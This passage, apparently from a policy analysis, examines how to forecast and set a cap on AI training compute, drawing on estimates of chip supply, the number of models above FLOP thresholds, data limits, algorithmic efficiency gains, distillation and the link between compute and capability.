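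Companies have good reason to hold back from very large training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, considers experiments essential before a long and costly run, because a mistake in the method would waste the whole investment. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it much better than smaller rivals.

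But a company can change how it divides its compute much faster than anyone can build a chip factory. To illustrate, take a developer with OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents, at the speed and utilisation of the earlier example:

| Use of the same chips | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Half the year's compute goes to R&D, and a tenth of that to one final run | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| All R&D chips work on one run for 100 days | 3.0 × 10^27 |
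| All chips, including those that serve customers, work on one run for 100 days | 6.0 × 10^27 |

The largest run in the bottom row is more than five times the size of the one in the top row, with no new chips. At 2.5-fold growth a year, supply would take almost two years to grow that much. The bottom row is extreme because the company would lose its revenue for over three months. Its chips are also spread over many sites, and some developers use several makes of chip that do not easily work together on one model. The middle row is more plausible, at least for a company in a race or one that expects a cap to begin soon. A forecast for timing a cap should therefore include the largest run a developer could manage, as well as the run it would normally choose.

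### Why the largest run can leave the trend in supply

Chip supply has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training run has been growing four- to fivefold. The extra growth must come from a developer having a larger share of the world's chips, using more of its chips in one run, training for longer, or doing arithmetic faster.

OpenAI's share of the world's compute has grown. Epoch AI estimates that the company quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. That share cannot keep growing indefinitely. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and grow it fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's supply. A forecaster who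 extends the growth of the largest training run to 2030 is assuming either that this limit won't slow that growth by then or that chip production will speed up.

The division between R&D and inference is harder to predict. Many forecasters expected inference to take a growing share as AI companies gained customers. Dean expected training to fall from 40% of AI compute in 2024 to 20% by the end of 2027. OpenAI's R&D share did fall between 2024 and 2025, but Anthropic's has moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic's stock-market filing, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, implies that serving customers took at most 44% of its compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. Its revenue rose fourteenfold over the same period. At least 66% of the 2026 spending went to training, research and the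 company's own use of its models, although that figure is partly the outlet's estimate.

Anthropic also told investors that customers wanted more compute than it had, yet it kept most of its chips for R&D. A forecaster therefore can't assume that commercial success will leave less compute for training, since the revenue may pay for more training. For this reason, some proposals would regulate how companies divide their compute.

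### How many models will pass a threshold

A cap also affects every developer behind the leader, so governments need to know how many models are likely to reach a given size. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, developers will have released between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and between 45 and 148 above 10^26 (both ranges are 90% intervals).

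Kumar and Manning first project that the total compute used for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is an average of two annual rates, with three-quarters of the weight on 3.4-fold, which they derive from Dean's forecast, and a quarter on 6.3-fold, the rate at which total training compute grew from 2017 to 2023. They then assume that training released models will use 40% of the compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

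Kumar and Manning next estimate the share of each year's training compute that goes to the largest model. Historically, this share has ranged from about 10% to 50%. GPT-3 accounted for 46% in 2020. They draw a value between 5% and 50% at random, with lower values more likely because they expect more companies to train at the largest scale.

Finally, they spread the remaining compute over smaller models. In the data for 2017 to 2023, the fraction of a year's compute that went to models up to a given size follows a simple rule:

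A(m) = m^k

Here m is the size of a model as a fraction of the year's largest, A(m) is the fraction of compute that went to models of that size or smaller, and k is close to 1. If k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest use 90% of the compute, and models between a tenth and a hundredth of its size use 9%. Kumar and Manning draw models at random from each size band until they have used up its compute. They repeat this 1,000 times to produce the intervals.

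| Models released by the end of the year (median and 90% interval) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Above 10^28 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 3 (0–8) |

The counts rise faster each year because of the rule for spreading compute across models. When k is 1, each tenfold band of model sizes gets ten times as much compute as the band below it, so every band contains about the same number of models. As the largest run grows, more of these bands lie above any fixed threshold.

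It also explains what happens when a regulator defines the threshold relative to the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning find that developers release about 14 to 16 models a year using at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run, with no clear trend from 2025 to 2028, although the intervals run from 6 to 35. A relative threshold would therefore keep a regulator's workload steady. It could not serve as a cap, because it rises whenever somebody trains a larger model. To make it a cap, the regulator would have to fix the reference run at a particular date, which would make the threshold absolute.

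Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their 90% intervals. But they had used data from the same years to build the model, which weakens this evidence. Their figure for the end of 2024 is a better check. It was 23 models above 10^25, close to the 24 that Epoch had counted.

The assumption that 40% of AI compute trains released models looks too high for OpenAI, whose final runs took only about 7% of its reported cloud spending in 2024. Since the 2024 count was right, the overall level may still be sound, but the forecast depends on how that share changes from here. The results depend even more on k. Raising the weight on the faster growth rate from 10% to 50% increases the median model count for 10^25 FLOP in 2028 from 150 to 195. Lowering k to between 0.5 and 0.7, so that smaller models get more of the compute, raises it to 359. Kumar and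 Manning consider a lower k a possible correction for their data, which come from Epoch's list of notable models and miss many small ones.

Epoch's forecast, published a month later, works in the opposite direction. It first projects the largest run from investment, chip prices and training time, then places the other models below it. Its median is 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and over 200 by 2030. The two forecasts agree fairly well until the end of 2026, when Kumar and Manning expect 24 models and Epoch about 30. For the end of 2027, Epoch's 80 is at the top of Kumar and Manning's range.

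The date of the first model above a high threshold is more useful for timing a cap than the number of models that follow, and the two studies are closer on that date. Kumar and Manning's median forecast and Epoch AI's median scenario both have the first models above 10^28 FLOP arriving in 2028. Epoch AI's date is 2027 in its aggressive scenario, where investors pay for a trillion-dollar cluster by 2030, and 2029 in its conservative scenario, where investment levels off at $30 billion per cluster. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both studies use the same historical data, so they could share the same error.

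Nobody can yet check either forecast against recent releases, because Epoch AI's list of models ends around the middle of 2025. The list has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be.

### Whether the data will run out

A larger run usually needs more data as well as more chips. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pre-training compute is approximately six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

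A common rule of thumb is that a developer gets the most from its compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting this into the formula gives:

training compute ≈ 0.3 × (number of tokens)²

Because compute grows with the square of the data, a run with ten times the compute needs only about three times the data. But any error in the estimate of the data is also squared. If the stock of text is three times larger than expected, it can support a run with nine times the expected compute.

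In 2024, Epoch researchers estimated the stock of usable public text written by humans at roughly 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. By the rule above, 300 trillion tokens would support a run of about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. An illustrative projection can start from Grok 4, which xAI trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and released in mid-2025. The largest run would reach the limit in mid-2028 if training compute grew fourfold a year, or in late 2029 if it grew 2.5-fold. Many developers use up the text sooner by training on more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained on more data takes less compute to run.

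Growth in compute probably would not stop at this date, which marks the end of only one way of training. Developers can repeat text or train on images and video, and Epoch AI's 2024 range for the data available by 2030 allows for these other media. In its 2025 forecast, Epoch accepted that public data are limited but thought this was unlikely to restrict training before 2030, partly because developers were getting better at using AI-generated data. Its report *AI in 2030* also found that the data bottleneck could probably be overcome. Epoch discloses that Google DeepMind commissioned that report. Google DeepMind has an interest in the answer, but Epoch had already reached a similar conclusion in 2024.

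Developers can make up for a shortage of text with synthetic data, but producing it takes compute. A developer has an existing model write explanations, solve problems or rephrase documents, discards the poor results and trains a new model on the rest. How far this can go depends on how well the developer can tell good results from bad. Checking is easy for a mathematical proof or a program with tests, and much harder for a historical essay or a business plan.

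Reinforcement learning further reduces the need for text, because the model's own attempts become the training data. The scarce input is then tasks that are hard enough to learn from and have answers a computer can check. There are no estimates of the supply of such tasks comparable to those for text, so forecasters can't predict when the tasks will run out.

A text shortage may affect a cap mainly by shifting compute to uses the cap doesn't count. Developers generate synthetic data by running an existing model, so Denain and Wu count the cost as R&D outside the final run. If text becomes scarce, the final run could level off in size while the total compute behind each new model keeps growing. A forecast of the largest run would then show a slowdown that had little to do with how fast models were improving.

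### The missing figures for 2026

All these forecasts start from the size of the largest training run so far, but the public record of it is out of date. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run as of July 2026 was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By then the model was a year old, and several companies had released much more capable ones. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published the training compute of its 2026 models, and there seems to be no careful outside estimate, only David Sacks's round figure of 10^27 FLOP. SpaceX said in a May filing, quoted by Willison (2026), that it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data centre, but the quoted passage doesn't give the size of the run.

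Outsiders used to estimate undisclosed training compute in several ways. If a developer reported the number of parameters and the amount of data, they could calculate the compute almost exactly. If it mentioned only a cost, they could convert dollars into chip-hours, though much less precisely. For example, Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, based on Anthropic's remark that the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

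When a developer reported nothing about a model's training, Epoch estimated the compute by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose training compute it knew. In trials on known models, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by as much as five. It is unreliable for recent models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, get part of their scores from compute used for inference, so Epoch doesn't apply the method to them. Better algorithms also raise scores without more compute, so a method calibrated on older models would overestimate the training compute of newer ones.

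The largest training run by the autumn of 2026 could therefore be anywhere from about 5 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^27 FLOP, a factor of seven or eight, or almost 0.9 OOM. It may still be near the low end if developers have put their effort into better methods and reinforcement learning. It would have reached the high end if it kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4. The illustration with OpenAI's stock shows that enough chips exist for a run of that size.

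If governments believe the danger begins at a hundred times the compute of today's best model, they can work out the date from the growth rate alone, without knowing how much compute that model used. But a cap has to state a number of operations. A hundred times today's level could be anything from 5 × 10^28 to 4 × 10^29 FLOP, and a cap based on the wrong end of that range would be far too strict or far too loose. The developers know the correct figure. The European Commission may know it for some models, because providers must notify the Commission of models above its threshold. The US no longer has a federal reporting requirement, so its government, which has the most influence over the leading developers, may have to rely on the same guesses as everyone else.

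## Algorithmic progress: why a fixed cap weakens

Developers keep improving model designs, training methods and data, so a capability that once took 10^27 FLOP may later take 10^26. A cap that keeps developers well short of a dangerous capability today will therefore stop doing so at some point, even if every developer obeys it.

### How long a cap holds

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference year. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, a run of 10^25 FLOP two years from now will achieve as much as a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP would today. With today as the reference, its effective compute is 9 × 10^25 FLOP. A cap holds until the effective compute of the largest legal run reaches the amount that the dangerous capability would take today:

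years the cap holds = log(compute needed today ÷ cap) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

Suppose the capability would take 10^27 FLOP today and the cap is 10^25. Methods must become 100 times more efficient (2 OOM) before a legal run can reach it. That takes about 4.2 years if efficiency improves 3× a year (0.48 OOM), 2 years at 10× a year, and 1.1 years at 60×.

A stricter cap adds less time when progress is fast. Making the cap in this example ten times lower adds about two years at 3× a year, but less than seven months at 60×. To keep capability constant, a government would have to lower the cap every year by the full efficiency gain, which is why some proposals call for a falling cap. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, developers can train it on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and in the extreme case on a single consumer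 chip.

CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) projected that the cost of training a model of any given capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years. It assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight to nine months, which accounts for a factor of roughly 130, and most of the rest came from cheaper hardware. It concluded that hardware restrictions would delay the spread of a capability by only two to three years. A FLOP cap is less vulnerable than hardware restrictions, because cheaper chips don't change how many operations a model needs. But CNAS's rate for algorithmic progress, about 2.7× a year, is now at the low end of the estimates.

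### How researchers estimate the rate

Those estimates run from about 3× to 60× a year. The simplest method is to choose a fixed result and track the smallest training run that achieves it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and found that the compute needed to match it fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7× a year. For language models, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. The measured rate depends on the target, however. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) explains that an easy target makes progress look slower, because early models could already reach it with a little more compute.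 GPT-2 is now a very easy target, so the 2.5× figure may be too low.

The usual figure of 3× a year comes from a statistical model. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. Ho and his co-authors replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the calendar year, then estimated the growth rates from language models published up to 2023. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5× to 64× a year. The example cap would hold for more than eleven years at 1.5× and for thirteen months at 64×.

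The equation also treats every developer in a given year as equally good, which is untrue. Anson Ho acknowledges this in Epoch AI's informal essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, where he cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

A later study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), uses test scores instead of the scaling law. It combines results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. To separate gains from extra compute from gains from better methods, the study uses Meta's Llama models. Meta trained several sizes in each generation by the same method, so differences within a generation come from compute alone. On average, the score rose by 0.168 each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by one. At the frontier, scores also rose by 0.297 a year beyond what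 extra compute explained. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of about 6 each year.

That result depends heavily on twelve Llama models. The Llama 2 generation alone gives 4× a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1× to 50×.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. MIRI researchers have proposed an international ban on training above a threshold, so they have a stake in how fast such a threshold weakens. For each of several capability levels on a benchmark index, Scher took the models that reached it with less compute than any before them and fitted a line through their compute over time. The compute needed fell 16× a year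 at the median level, and about 60× a year when he averaged the levels using his own weights.

The weighted average of 60× a year depends heavily on one level, where the compute required falls 30,000× a year. This is partly because the first model to reach that level was Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less about a week later, too soon for new efficiency gains to explain the difference. Even without Grok 3, the compute for this level falls more than 3,000× a year, which is still hard to believe. Leaving out this level lowers the weighted average to about 25×. The median is less sensitive to such outliers, and a direct comparison also supports a high rate. Alibaba trained one of its Qwen3 models with a tenth of the compute of a Qwen2.5 model released seven and a half months earlier, and the newer model scored higher. Scher expects about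 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. One critic of his method, asked to forecast the same index, predicted a fall of about 13×.

Experiments give much lower numbers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models from scratch with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Efficiency, measured by scores on ten fairly easy tests, improved by only 1.57× a year. But their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the example cap, and they left out synthetic data, methods that companies keep secret, and everything developers do after pre-training. The result is closer to a lower bound on the leading developers' progress than to an estimate of it.

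| Basis of the estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Years the example cap holds |
|---|---|---|
| Small training experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 10.2 |
| Statistical model of language models up to 2023 | 3× | 4.2 |
| Combined benchmark scores and training compute | 6× | 2.6 |
| Median fall across capability levels, 2023–2025 | 16× | 1.7 |
| Weighted average of the same levels | 60× | 1.1 |

Much of the difference comes from what each method counts. The 3× figure covers only pre-training, while the higher figures include at least some of the gains from reinforcement learning and other later training. The 16× and 60× figures also include any gains from copying a stronger model, which the 6× estimate tries to exclude. Developers also optimise for benchmarks, so scores may rise faster than useful ability. Taking this into account, Ho guesses that the rate is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval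 of 2× to 50×.

The official *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a lower range of 2× to 6× a year, citing a 2024 study. A government using that range would expect the example cap to hold for 2.6 to 6.6 years. Dario Amodei guessed about 4× in 2025, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). An analysis of falling prices for AI services gives about 3× after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition. For planning a cap, 3× looks optimistic and 10× prudent.

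### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Scher distinguishes catching up from advancing the frontier, and the difference matters a great deal for a cap. Developers catch up when they use less compute to reach a capability that some model already has, and they advance the frontier when they reach a capability that no model has had before. Researchers can measure catching up directly from release dates, scores and compute. To measure efficiency at the frontier, they would have to know how much compute older methods, such as those of 2020, would have needed to produce today's best model. Nobody has tried to produce such a model with old methods, so researchers train small models with them and extrapolate.

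Catching up to an existing model is probably easier than developing new capabilities, because a developer can use that model to generate training data and knows in advance that the goal is achievable. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) likewise suggest in *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation, that better methods may cut the cost of existing capabilities faster than they produce new ones.

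The right rate for a cap therefore depends on whether a model with the dangerous capability already exists. If governments act before anyone has trained one, developers have no stronger model to copy and must advance the frontier with the compute the cap allows. If someone has already trained one, or trains one in a country that hasn't joined the agreement, the catch-up rate applies to everyone with access to that model. At 16× a year, the example cap would then last twenty months.

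Hernandez and Brown give a reason to doubt that the frontier rate is always lower. Before a capability first appears, older methods may need an astronomical amount of compute to achieve it. Efficiency may then improve greatly before the first success, but no dataset records the improvement because no earlier model reached the target. A regulator's estimate that a capability is a hundred times out of reach is based on current methods, so one good idea could make it useless.

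### Whether less compute slows the search for better methods

So far we have assumed that the yearly efficiency gain is fixed. But researchers need chips to find and test new methods, so limits on compute might reduce the gain and keep the cap effective for longer.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea against the historical record. He listed 36 improvements to pre-training that Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including some carried over from earlier models. For each one, he used the original paper to add up the operations in its experiments, where he could, and noted the hardware's speed. The Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. Some of these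 were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers can check without training a whole model.

He then counted how many of the improvements would have fitted under various limits on researchers' total operations or on the speed of their hardware. Even limiting operations to the training compute of GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have excluded only about half of them, as would limiting hardware to the speed of eight H100s. Both limits are far stricter than any cap on training runs in the range discussed here. The Transformer's experiments used 1/250,000 of the 10^25 FLOP in the example.

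Barnett's method probably understates the compute that research takes. Papers seldom report failed experiments, and other teams often do the large-scale testing later. He also had no data on methods that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have not published. But researchers short of chips would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner, so a strict limit might exclude fewer improvements than he counted. Excluding half of the improvements also would not necessarily halve the rate of progress, because he weights them equally and some are worth far more than others.

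The compute needed to develop algorithmic improvements is also rising. Among improvements that needed a meaningful amount, it grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median in 2028 will be around 10^24 FLOP. Limits near that level might slow research, but the example cap is ten times higher.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) offer the best evidence on the other side in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to account for an earlier estimate that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed newer features from a small Transformer to see how much more compute training then needed. Together, the features they tested explained an efficiency gain of less than 10×, and adding others from published studies brought the total to less than 100×.

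To explain the gap, they compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8× at an easy target to 29× at a harder one. Extending these results to the largest models of 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360×. The switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data together made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

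If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress came from applying a few known methods to ever larger runs. A cap would end that part of the progress by stopping runs from growing, so estimates based on past progress would be too high. New methods whose advantage grows with scale would also be harder to find, because that advantage may not show up in small experiments.

The extrapolation is the weak point, since their largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters and Ho notes that they extended the results across five orders of magnitude. They also didn't test improvements in data. Patel and Han found that better data had contributed a 12-fold gain since 2019 and better model designs only 3.7-fold, although they suspect careful data selection matters less for large models. Ho also observes that capabilities rose during the year before his essay without much growth in training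 compute, which is hard to explain if most gains depend on scale.

The two findings are compatible, because Barnett measured how much compute it takes to invent a method and Gundlach measured how much a method helps at different training scales. Together they suggest that a cap on individual runs would leave most invention possible but make some inventions less useful. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly under a cap than it has in the past, but nobody has measured how much more slowly.

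A cap on individual runs also does not reduce a company's total compute. Final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so most of its research would continue as before, and the company could move chips intended for a larger run to experiments. Limiting the total supply of chips would affect research more, and Whitfill and colleagues have modelled how much more. For illustration, if research speed rises with the square root of available compute, a fivefold cut in compute would slow research by a factor of 2.2. At an initial rate of progress of 10× a year, the example cap would then hold for four and a half years instead of two.

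AI systems that do research could instead speed up algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each one-point rise on Epoch's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since AI coding agents arrived, and it seems to be rising, though shortages of compute for experiments could hold it down. Even a modest acceleration would make a cap weaken sooner. If efficiency improved 3× in the first year and 10× a year after that, the example cap would hold for two and a half years instead of four.

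Barnett concludes in *The Closing Window* that a government wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as training. He suggests tracking and interviewing researchers, and notes that relatively few can advance the frontier. This is much more intrusive than counting operations, and it would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

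### Distillation and longer inference

Some ways of getting more from a capped run hardly depend on new research. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one's outputs. An early example was DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% of the compute. Developers normally count only the small model's own training, so distillation looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency even though somebody had to train the large model first.

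In the example, a saving of that size would cover 1.5 of the 2 OOM between the cap and the dangerous capability, and ordinary progress at 3× a year would cover the rest in about a year. But distillation mainly passes on what the large model can already do, so it would weaken a cap greatly if someone had already trained a dangerous model when the cap came into force, but only a little otherwise. Governments could partly close this loophole by counting the large model's compute towards the small one's total, or by controlling who may use the large model. Companies already restrict access for commercial reasons. For example, Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI staff's access to its Claude models.

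Longer inference moves computation to after training, where the cap doesn't apply. Reasoning models tend to do better on hard problems the more steps they take before answering. Ho estimates that the first such models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. In the example, that is half the distance to the dangerous capability. Scher's figures already include some of this effect, because he scored reasoning models at their highest setting and didn't count the inference compute.

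These gains require more computation for every answer, and each further improvement usually takes many times more computation than the last. This requirement may not protect anyone, because a malicious user may need only a few good answers. Scher cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

Barnett accepts that governments may have to monitor inference too, and he expects this to be much harder than monitoring training. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Much depends on how long a model must run before it becomes dangerous. If running it that long takes a large cluster, inspectors who already watch such clusters for illegal training could also check for dangerous inference. If a handful of chips is enough, a cap on training has to prevent anyone from training the model.

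## How compute relates to capability, and what a slower supply delays

To set a cap on training compute, a government has to estimate how many operations it takes to train a model with a dangerous ability, such as carrying out a long cyberattack unaided. Researchers can predict a model's loss very well from its training compute, and its average test scores fairly well, but they are much worse at predicting when a particular ability will appear. The relation between compute and capability also determines how long a slowdown in chip supply would delay such an ability.

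### What scaling laws predict

A language model's loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the word that comes next. Developers fit a scaling law to the losses of small models and use it to predict the loss of a much larger one before training it. These predictions are usually good, but nobody can tell from a loss figure whether a model will be able to find a security flaw in a bank's software.

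Predictions for particular tasks often fail. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks on which an earlier study had tested models of different sizes. Scores improved smoothly enough to extrapolate on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores stayed flat, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or fell as the loss improved. The set-up of the test also mattered. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

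Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain part of the problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They show that the correlation with compute weakens at each step of scoring a multiple-choice test. The model first gives the correct answer a probability, which compute predicts well. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share drops to 40% when the scorer compares the correct answer with the few wrong ones listed, and drops again when the scorer marks each answer simply as right or wrong.

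A scaling law for loss predicts the probability a model gives to the correct answer but not the probabilities it gives to wrong answers, and accuracy depends on both. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and a tempting wrong answer 1%, and a larger model gives them 10% and 12%. The larger model gives the correct answer five times the probability, but it gets the question wrong because it gives the wrong answer a higher probability still.

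One way around this is to predict scores from loss instead of compute. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have much the same abilities, even if their size and design differ. That helps a developer planning its next model more than it helps a regulator, because rival developers use different data and keep changing them. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction for particular tasks as an unsolved problem.

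A regulator may need to predict only what the best developers can get out of a given amount of compute, rather than what a typical model can do. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from several thousand openly available models and six benchmarks. For each benchmark, it estimates the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute should fall below. At 10^24 FLOP, that score is 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

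They then checked each curve against models from the following three months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the old curve. Post-training, the work developers do on a model after pre-training, also made more difference in mathematics. Models without it were far below the curve there, but already close to it on tests of knowledge. A cap based on such a curve would therefore be most reliable if the danger came from what a model knows. If the danger comes from long chains of reasoning, as it probably does for cyberattacks and AI research, the curve could be out of date within months.

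### From compute to an index or a time horizon

Forecasters get steadier trends by combining many tests. In the method behind Epoch's capability index, Ho and colleagues give every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and α sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, a computer can work out all the values together and compare models that have no benchmark in common. These comparisons matter because a typical benchmark becomes too easy within one to three years, according to Epoch AI.

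Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch's data that the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A year of recent progress is therefore equivalent to a little less than a tenfold increase in effective compute.

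Index points mean little to most people, so many forecasters prefer the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and works out how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to 50%. A model with a horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. Ho and colleagues found that the index predicts this measure fairly well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit:

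time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

They estimate that C rises by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. By this formula, ten times the training compute should then make the time horizon about four times as long if methods don't change.

### Whether a dangerous capability has a FLOP value

In principle, these relations can turn a capability threshold into a compute cap. Suppose a government decides that the danger begins 30 index points above today's best model. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 points, reaching that level takes 100 times today's effective compute. But newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a line fitted across models from different years may overstate how much compute contributes. If a tenfold increase adds only 10 points, reaching the same level takes 1,000 times today's compute.

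The size of today's largest run is also uncertain, at somewhere between 5 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Together, the two uncertainties put the danger level in this example between 5 × 10^28 and 4 × 10^30 FLOP with today's methods, a factor of 80, or 1.9 OOM. If effective compute grows by 1.1 OOM a year, as in the illustration at the start, the earliest and latest possible dates for reaching that level are about 21 months apart.

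The argument for assigning a value anyway is that the overall trend is smooth. Cunningham and colleagues describe the relation between capability and the logarithm of compute as nearly a straight line over many orders of magnitude. A dangerous project such as a long cyberattack also takes many skills, so an average over many tests may predict it better than any single test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that a compute limit also covers dangers that evaluators haven't thought to test for. It proposes adjusting the limit whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than the previous best. Regulators could then correct for better methods, but only after someone had used them.

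Smooth average performance can hide sudden changes on individual tasks. Some of the tasks that Lourie and colleagues examined showed no progress until models reached a certain size, and results from smaller models did not predict the change. If a dangerous ability behaves like this, no trend will show where it begins. Raman and colleagues describe the resulting difficulty in choosing a threshold. A threshold above the level of today's largest models covers abilities that nobody can predict. If the threshold is set at that level, dangerous abilities may already exist, and if it is set lower, it may burden harmless models.

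Post-training is another reason the same capability can correspond to very different amounts of compute. According to Epoch AI, models without reasoning training have gained 6 index points a year since September 2024, compared with 14 for the frontier as a whole. A FLOP value that a government fixed in the summer of 2024 would soon have been too high, because developers learned to get more capability from similar models.

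Measurements are also least reliable for the most capable models, which matter most for a cap. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how hard those benchmarks are. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR also warns on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a model some time after release or not at all. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their training compute, according to Epoch AI, so any fitted line relies heavily on older and more open models.

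The S-shaped curve in the index's formula is an assumption, and it determines how much improvement a point represents. Ten points at the top of the scale may not represent the same improvement as ten points lower down, so a government can't be sure that the last 30 points before the danger level will take as much compute as the previous 30.

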